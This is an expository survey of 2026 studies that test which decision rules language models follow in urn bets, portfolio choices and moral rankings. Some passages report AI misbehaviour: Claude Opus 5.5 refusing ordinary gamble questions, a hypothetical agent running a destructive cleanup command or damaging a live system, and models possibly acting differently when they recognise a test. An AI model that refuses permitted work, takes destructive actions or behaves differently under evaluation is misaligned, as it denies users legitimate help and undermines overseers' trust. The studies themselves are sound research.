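Another design lets the subject pick the winning colour. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) records human choices from a 15-ball version of Ellsberg's urn with 5 red balls. Subjects name a colour and state the most they would stake for a chance to win 100 Czech crowns. The other 10 balls are black or yellow, so those two colours cannot both seem less likely than red. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore never has a reason to prefer red to both. A second question repeats Ellsberg's choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". The stakes also show how strongly someone prefers the known odds.

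Choices about amounts give similar information. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses an experiment in which people divided a budget among three securities. Each security paid in a different state, and only one state had known odds. Under expected utility, buying more of the known state's security than of a cheaper one makes sense only if the known state seems more likely than the state in which the cheaper one pays. Someone who does this twice, with a different uncertain security as the cheaper one each time, would have to think the known state more likely than either of the others, which is impossible if its stated chance is one in three.

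### Utilities, noise and memory

The numbers in the four-act table are utilities, but a tester can only specify amounts of money or points. A system that follows the Laplace rule and values money by its square root gives a₁ a total of about 3.8 and a₂ a total of 4, so it picks a₂. Maximin would pick a₂ too, so this choice doesn't show which rule the system follows. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013) describes the same difficulty with known odds, where one decision-maker avoids a possible disaster and another takes the gamble, though both maximise expected utility.

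The tester can reduce this problem by using chances of winning a single prize as the payoffs. If payoffs from −1 to 4 become chances from 0 to 100 per cent, each unit becomes 20 percentage points. For a system that treats known odds as expected utility theory requires, utility then rises linearly with the chance of winning, however much the system values the prize. A system that weighs known odds differently, as Buchak's agents do, would still mislead the tester.

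Maximin and minimax regret are especially hard to tell apart when the system's utilities are unknown. *Smart Transformations* (2015) treats minimising regret as maximin applied to transformed payoffs, so a system that seems to follow minimax regret could be following maximin with utilities the tester hasn't guessed. Adding a₆ to the menu helps distinguish the two rules, because ordinary utilities don't depend on which other options are available.

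Language models also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Much of this variation comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, so a single run is weak evidence of which rule a model follows. If a model picks a₂ about half the time, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 10 percentage points after 25 runs and 5 after 100. Even if the share were known exactly, an even split between a₁ and a₂ could come from indifference or from a model that alternates between two rules.

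Ellsberg published his urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, and textbooks have repeated them since. A model may therefore have learned that the typical answer is the known urn, or that a rational agent should be indifferent, and repeat that answer without weighing the options. A tester can detect this by telling the model that each urn holds 100 balls, that at least 60 are red in the unknown urn and exactly 50 in the known urn, and that drawing red wins. Every rule favours the unknown urn, so a model that chooses the known one is probably repeating a memorised answer.

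Asking for reasons helps only if the tester checks them. *Behavioral Economics of AI* prompts models to explain each choice in fewer than 50 words. If a model's explanation is that it is protecting itself against the worst outcome, it should switch to a₁ when the bonus makes a₁'s worst outcome better than that of any other act.

### Measuring how closely choices follow expected utility

A system may follow a rule most of the time without following it perfectly. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a graded measure for this. He assumes that a system picks act r from a menu with probability

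P(r) = exp(λ × EU(r)) / [sum over all acts j of exp(λ × EU(j))]

He calls the number λ the system's sensitivity to expected utility. Suppose utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and two acts have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5. A system with λ = 0 picks the better act half the time. A system with λ = 20 picks it 88 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 100 almost always does.

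A statistical program estimates the system's beliefs, its utilities and λ together from its choices. The method doesn't need a list of correct answers, which nobody has for many real decisions. It also doesn't judge the system by its results, because that would reward luck.

In simulations where Helzner knew the true values, the program estimated λ well but could hardly recover the beliefs and utilities, because a choice depends on them only through expected utility. A 50 per cent chance of something worth 0.6 and a 60 per cent chance of something worth 0.5 both have an expected utility of 0.3, so the choice can't show which description is right. Gambles with stated odds leave only the utilities to estimate, but when Helzner replaced 25 of 50 choices with such gambles, the range of plausible utilities shrank by less than 1 per cent. Doubling the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 cut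 the error in λ by 27 per cent.

Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two 2024 models that their makers have since replaced several times. One task was to decide which insurance claims deserved investigation, and the other was to choose among gambles on urns, some with unknown proportions. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures. Early runs showed that an option's position affected the answers, so Helzner presented every problem three times with the options in different places.

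In both tasks, GPT-4o's sensitivity fell as the temperature rose. In the urn task, the estimate of λ dropped from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates showed no clear trend in either task. That doesn't show that the two models differ, because in the insurance task the test could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 or more in Claude's λ per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's fall was about 25.

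The trial shows that the method runs on real models, but it provides little evidence about how either model chooses. Both models first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose among the assessments, so temperature could have affected either stage. With 30 items per task, the choices gave at most 29 independent comparisons for estimating the 64 or 96 numbers that described a model's beliefs, and more answers about the same items could not have determined those numbers.

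The trial doesn't test ambiguity aversion, although its gambles resemble Ellsberg's. In Helzner's formula, a model that avoids unknown urns looks like one that maximises expected utility and expects to lose on them, so it could have a high λ. But if no beliefs fit the model's choices, the formula treats the misfit as noise and gives a low λ. A system that followed maximin perfectly could therefore score as an erratic maximiser of expected utility.

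The formula would also work with other rules that assign each act a number, so a tester could put in an act's worst outcome or its Hurwicz value and see which version predicts new choices best. Helzner leaves such versions to later work and warns that maxmin expected utility would make the estimation harder. Levi's rule doesn't fit the formula, because it can permit two acts without ranking them as equal. The tester would also need problems on which the rules disagree, and they agree on most of the everyday choices that people give to AI systems.

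## Do the choices of current AI models satisfy these rules?

Six studies from 2026 gave language models gambles and dilemmas. Most of the questions state the odds or involve no chance, so they provide only indirect evidence about rules for unknown probabilities. The closest test of those rules is a bet on an urn whose contents the model doesn't know.

### Bets on an unknown urn

*Sparks of Rationality* offered models a choice between two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in an unstated proportion. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize. The researchers varied the size of the prize, the wording and the order of the options. They used small models that anyone can download, including Meta's Llama 3.1, Olmo3-7B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They ran some models both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes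 out its reasoning before it answers.

Most of the models picked the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show. One version of Olmo3 mostly chose based on the order in which the urns appeared, which made it seem to have no preference. Qwen3-8B's choices were erratic.

These results don't establish ambiguity aversion, because only red ever won. The models may simply have expected few red balls in the unknown urn.

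The equal prizes cause another problem. Suppose the prize is $30, utility is proportional to money, and each possible mix of balls in the unknown urn is a state. The known urn is worth $15 in every state, while the unknown urn is worth anything from $0 to $30, depending on the state. The table shows what each rule recommends in this case and when the unknown urn pays a little more.

| | Both urns pay $30 | Unknown urn pays $33 |
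|---|---|---|
| Maximin | known urn | known urn |
| Minimax regret | tie | unknown urn |
| Hurwicz | known urn if α is below 0.5 | known urn if α is below 0.45 |
| Laplace | tie | unknown urn |

With equal prizes, the largest regret is $15 for both urns. Choosing the known urn gives up $15 in expected winnings if every ball in the unknown urn is red, and choosing the unknown urn gives up the same amount if none is. The Laplace rule also ranks the urns equally, so a model could follow either minimax regret or the Laplace rule and still pick the known urn every time. If the unknown urn's prize had been 10% larger, both rules would have favored that urn, while maximin would still have favored the known one.

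The same study also tested one of these models, Qwen3-4B, on gambles with known odds. The model chose between a sure amount and a 30 to 70 per cent chance of a larger prize. A 30 per cent chance of $28 is worth $8.40 on average, so an agent that maximises expected winnings prefers a sure $10. An agent that ignored the stated chance and treated winning and losing as equally likely would value the gamble at $14 and take it. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-4B changed from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value overtook the sure amount.

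This model used the odds when it had them but still avoided the urn with unknown odds. The data are consistent with the model switching to a worst-case rule, assigning pessimistic probabilities to that urn, or breaking a tie in favour of the more familiar option.

Qwen3-4B's preference was also easy to shift. When the researchers added a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activity, it chose the known urn less often, especially for large prizes. When they instead asked it in the prompt to act sad, it chose the known urn slightly more often. A tester who attributed a decision rule to this model would have to say under what conditions the rule holds.

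*Behavioral Economics of AI* avoids the first problem by letting models bet on both colours. It put this question and other classic psychology questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all now several generations old. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. These totals combine several departures from expected utility, so they don't measure ambiguity aversion alone.

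### Dominated options

Dominance is the least demanding of the rules. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) report that the choices of all twelve models they tested satisfy a version of it, stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

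Unlike the dominance principles for ignorance, stochastic dominance requires probabilities. Suppose the payoffs of two bets depend on the toss of a fair coin. The first pays 10 on heads, the second pays 11 on tails, and each otherwise pays nothing. The second stochastically dominates the first because it offers the same chance of a larger prize. But it doesn't dominate the first state by state, since the first pays more on heads. An agent with no idea whether the coin was fair couldn't use stochastic dominance here.

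Buchanan and Foster instead described each option as a portfolio with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around their average. In the relevant questions, one portfolio had both the higher expected return and the lower standard deviation. All twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, scored a perfect 1.000 for favouring it.

A portfolio can have a higher average return and less spread than another without stochastically dominating it. A certain return of 10 per cent is better on both measures than an even chance of 5 or 13 per cent. But only the second could return more than 12 per cent, so someone who cared mainly about reaching that level could reasonably choose it. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that a rational agent who likes risk might prefer the riskier portfolio. Their result shows that the models favour high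 returns and low spread when the question states both figures.

The standard for a perfect score is also less strict than it sounds, because a model passes if it is more likely to choose the better portfolio than the worse one, after a correction for the order of the options. It could choose the worse one four times in ten and still pass.

Some sample answers in *Sparks of Rationality* come closer to a test of dominance between outcomes. In one question, the first option saves one life for certain. The second saves five lives with a 25 per cent chance and three with a 75 per cent chance. The second is better whatever happens, so the probabilities don't matter. Yet Qwen3-4B chose to save one life after the researchers told it to pretend to be a frightened human. Its written reasoning mentioned the fear of saving nobody, although both options save at least one person. When they told it to act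 angry, it chose the better option. Qwen3-8B, also told to act angry, gave $20 and $30 equal preference when asked which it would rather receive.

These are single answers from small models playing a role, so we can't tell from them how often models make such mistakes. But they show that a few sentences in a prompt can lead a model to violate a principle that every decision rule for unknown probabilities satisfies.

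Buchanan and Foster also tested whether an irrelevant option affects the choice. They added a third portfolio that was worse on both figures than each of the first two, and measured how the odds of choosing the first over the second changed. If the odds change by a factor of k, the score is

2 / (1 + k)

which is 1 if nothing changes. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50, a factor of 3, and GPT-4o scored 0.30, a factor of between 5 and 6. Gemma 4 did worst, with 0.12, a factor of about 15.

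Such shifts don't necessarily violate menu independence, which concerns the ranking of two acts. If a model's odds of choosing one portfolio over another fall from 100:1 to 10:1, it still prefers the same portfolio. The ranking could reverse only if the model was nearly indifferent to begin with. The shifts don't suggest minimax regret either, because the question gives no states from which to calculate regrets, and the added portfolio resembles a₅, the control that shouldn't change anyone's choice.

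The layout of the question is a more likely cause. Some models nearly always chose the same label when both portfolios were identical, and those models' choices tended to shift the most when a third option appeared.

### Gambles with known odds

Buchanan and Foster went on to estimate each model's attitude to risk. They assumed that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, at

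μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a higher β means more caution. Every model had a positive β, but the estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. With Qwen3-8B's β, the first is worth 4.6 and the second 6.9. With the β of Ministral 3, a model from the French company Mistral, the first is worth 3.6 and the second −1.4. Two people who delegated the same investment to these models would end up with different portfolios.

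A developer can change this attitude with further training. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to lower its β from 0.009, once to 0.0045 and once to 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral. The model's choices closely matched the target each time. A model's caution about money may therefore reflect little more than its latest training.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports that newer models have mostly moved towards risk neutrality. In the basic question, a model chooses between a sure amount of an invented currency called tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens, and the amount at which the model stops gambling measures its attitude to risk.

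The switching point was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but Mikaelson and colleagues count a switching point of about 9.5 as perfectly risk neutral because the sure amount rises in steps of one token. A model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 over the gamble has a measured switching point of 9.5.

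Even odds make it hard to tell which rule explains these choices. If the sure amount is s, a model that gambles could miss out on s tokens, and one that refuses could miss out on 20 − s. Under minimax regret, a model would gamble when s is below 10. It would do the same under the Laplace rule, the Hurwicz rule with α at one half, and expected value. Only maximin differs, because under it a model would take any sure amount above zero. Even GPT-4.1 wasn't following maximin, since its switching point of 7.57 means it usually gambled when offered a sure 7 tokens.

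The models' explanations favour expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues compared older and newer models from seven families and had two other AI models classify their written reasons, including those for all 13,538 choices that departed from expected value. Most of the older models had calculated the expected value, nearly always correctly, but they let details of the story override it more often than the newer models did. Among choices that did follow expected value, the share whose explanations never engaged with the story rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. The written reasons may not be the real ones, as Mikaelson and colleagues point out, but the choices changed in the same direction.

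In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, by contrast, larger and more advanced models departed from expected utility more often on questions about preferences. The two studies used different questions, and the newer one includes models released long after GPT-4 and Claude 3. The trend among early models may have reversed, or newer models may treat a plain gamble as an arithmetic problem.

Risk neutrality over tokens doesn't carry over fully to money. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The largest gamble paid $5 million or $15 million. GPT-5.6 Sol would give it up for about $9.2 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash for about $8.5 million, and Claude Sonnet 5 for about $7.6 million. All four were more cautious with larger sums. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4 per cent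 of risk neutrality across the whole range.

This doesn't prove that the four models depart from expected utility, because a second $5 million may be worth much less than the first. Mikaelson and colleagues say they haven't tried to separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it places on more money.

Some models also chose differently depending on who would benefit. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stopped gambling at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.76 when choosing for a human. Opus 5 stopped at 9.10 for itself, 7.98 for a human and 9.48 for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at 9.50 in every case. These differences aren't necessarily a fault, because a model that expects people to dislike risk has a good reason to be more careful on their behalf.

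### Claude Opus 5 and 5.5

Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend towards risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues' figures show that it was much less stable than the other three models, although they describe it in one passage as much more stable. When the models answered the same question repeatedly, Opus 5's switching point varied by 0.312 tokens, while none of the others varied by more than 0.034. Showing all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved Opus 5's switching point by 1.459 tokens but didn't move the others.

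The difference was larger in realistic stories. The benchmark included thirteen of these, six about human matters such as medicine and farming and seven about AI systems. Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the thirteen. In one, a pension fund for teachers can earn a certain 5.5 per cent a year or take an even chance of 12 or 2 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious in this story. In a version of this choice, Opus 5 noted that the gamble had the higher expected return, but chose the certain return because a shortfall would hurt retired people who couldn't recover from it.

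That argument is about how much the outcomes matter. It is consistent with expected utility, since losing part of a pension may hurt a teacher more than an equal gain would help her.

In another story, an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10 that way. Opus 5 chose the sure 14, although the gamble averages 45. It wrote that it didn't value making decisions alone and that human oversight catches its errors. The choice would be extremely risk-averse if Opus 5's utility were the number of decisions it made alone, but if it doesn't consider more autonomy better, we can't infer from this choice how it handles risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol treated autonomy as a quantity to maximise, and took the gamble even when the sure option was 34.

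Cautious choices changed least under rewording when a story attached a definite disaster to the low outcome, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Rewording these stories moved the switching point by 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 when the low outcome had no stated consequence. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that some models treat the threshold for disaster as a line they must never cross. This resembles Rawls's condition that maximin suits choices with an intolerable worst outcome. However, the low outcome in these stories had a probability of one half, and at those odds expected utility also recommends caution if the disaster is bad enough.

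Opus 5 answered all 17,750 of its questions, but Opus 5.5 refused so many that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every question about tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no use, and up to a third of the gambles presented without a story. Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as extremely risk averse, but refusing to answer is different from choosing the safe option. In the story about autonomy, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option did. The order can't change which option is safer, so these refusals are more likely a reaction to the wording.

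### Do the choices form a ranking?

Maximin, the Hurwicz rule, the Laplace rule and expected utility all rank acts, so a model that follows one of them won't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, apart from occasional errors. Minimax regret can produce such a cycle if the model compares acts two at a time, but only when the acts differ in how well they do in various states.

Cycles were rare in the models' preferences over portfolios. Buchanan and Foster checked sets of three portfolios in which a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. Eleven models ranked the first above the third at least 95 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to do so in about one case in seven.

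Moral choices were much less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories about wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each story described a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. They used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

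In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and deciding each pair by coin toss would produce a ranking only about once in 400 attempts, so the models' choices had some structure. But only eight sets met the stricter condition that the model give at least 90 per cent probability to every choice the ranking implied. Six of those eight came from GPT-5.2.

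Reversing the order of the two stories also changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, it moved physical harm from the worst violation to nearly the least bad for Grok, xAI's model. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same tidy ranking. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

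The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better if allowed to reason. But models can give contradictory answers even when a question has a correct one. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven downloadable models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair several times, with different wordings and in both orders.

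If a model had one ranking and made random errors, it would sometimes get close comparisons wrong, but cycles involving strong preferences would be rare. Chawla and colleagues found more of these cycles than any single ranking with independent errors could explain, for nearly every model and task. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Significant cycles remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

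They propose that such a model has several rankings and uses different ones in different runs. Suppose it uses the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. Each order is consistent, but the model prefers A to B in two-thirds of runs, B to C in two-thirds, and C to A in two-thirds. Elections can produce the same kind of cycle even when every voter is consistent.

On their estimates, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral and factual tasks, but its choices about jokes required about three. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the moral dilemmas required nearly five. The evidence for several rankings is indirect, because cycles could also arise if a model's errors are linked across comparisons or if it tends to judge different pairs by different features.

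Average choices can mislead a tester about which decision rule a model follows. Suppose a model follows maximin in half its runs and maximax in the rest. In the four-act table, it will pick a₂ half the time and a₃ half the time. A tester who sees only the totals could conclude that the model follows the Hurwicz rule with α at exactly 1/4, where those two acts tie. She could find the mistake by raising the best payoff of a₃ from 4 to 5. A model that followed the Hurwicz rule with that α would then always pick a₃, while the mixed model would still split its choices.

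The orderly portfolio choices make it more plausible that a model follows a rule when the payoffs are numbers, but we can't infer from them that it follows the same rule in moral choices, where it may not have a stable ranking of the options.

### From gambles to action

A model that chooses well between gambles may still act recklessly when it controls real tools. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what an agent does in situations that matter for safety. They also note that their gambles all have even odds, whereas the most worrying decisions involve a small chance of an extreme outcome. A model may also answer differently if it recognises a question as a test.

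In a lottery question, the researcher has already listed the possible outcomes and whatever is known about their probabilities. An agent at work has to notice for itself that a choice is risky, list the possible outcomes and judge how likely they are. The agent that finds the command "tidy" on a server could maximise expected value perfectly in lottery questions and still run the command, because it never considered the backups.

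Accidents are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose an agent damages a live system during a security test. It may have believed the system was part of the test, and so never considered that the damage could be real. It may have considered real damage but thought it very unlikely. Or it may have expected the damage and cared more about finishing the task. An investigator can't distinguish these cases from a record of the agent's commands, and the agent's written reasoning is an imperfect guide. Without knowing what the agent believed, the investigator can't infer which decision rule it followed, if any.

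A better test would give a model the same choice twice, once as a lottery question and once as a task on an isolated but working server. If the models that prefer the sure amount in the lottery question also stop to ask the engineer during the task, their risk profiles would help predict how they act. Mikaelson and colleagues leave to future research whether the profiles predict risky behaviour such as breaking safety rules or gaming a reward.
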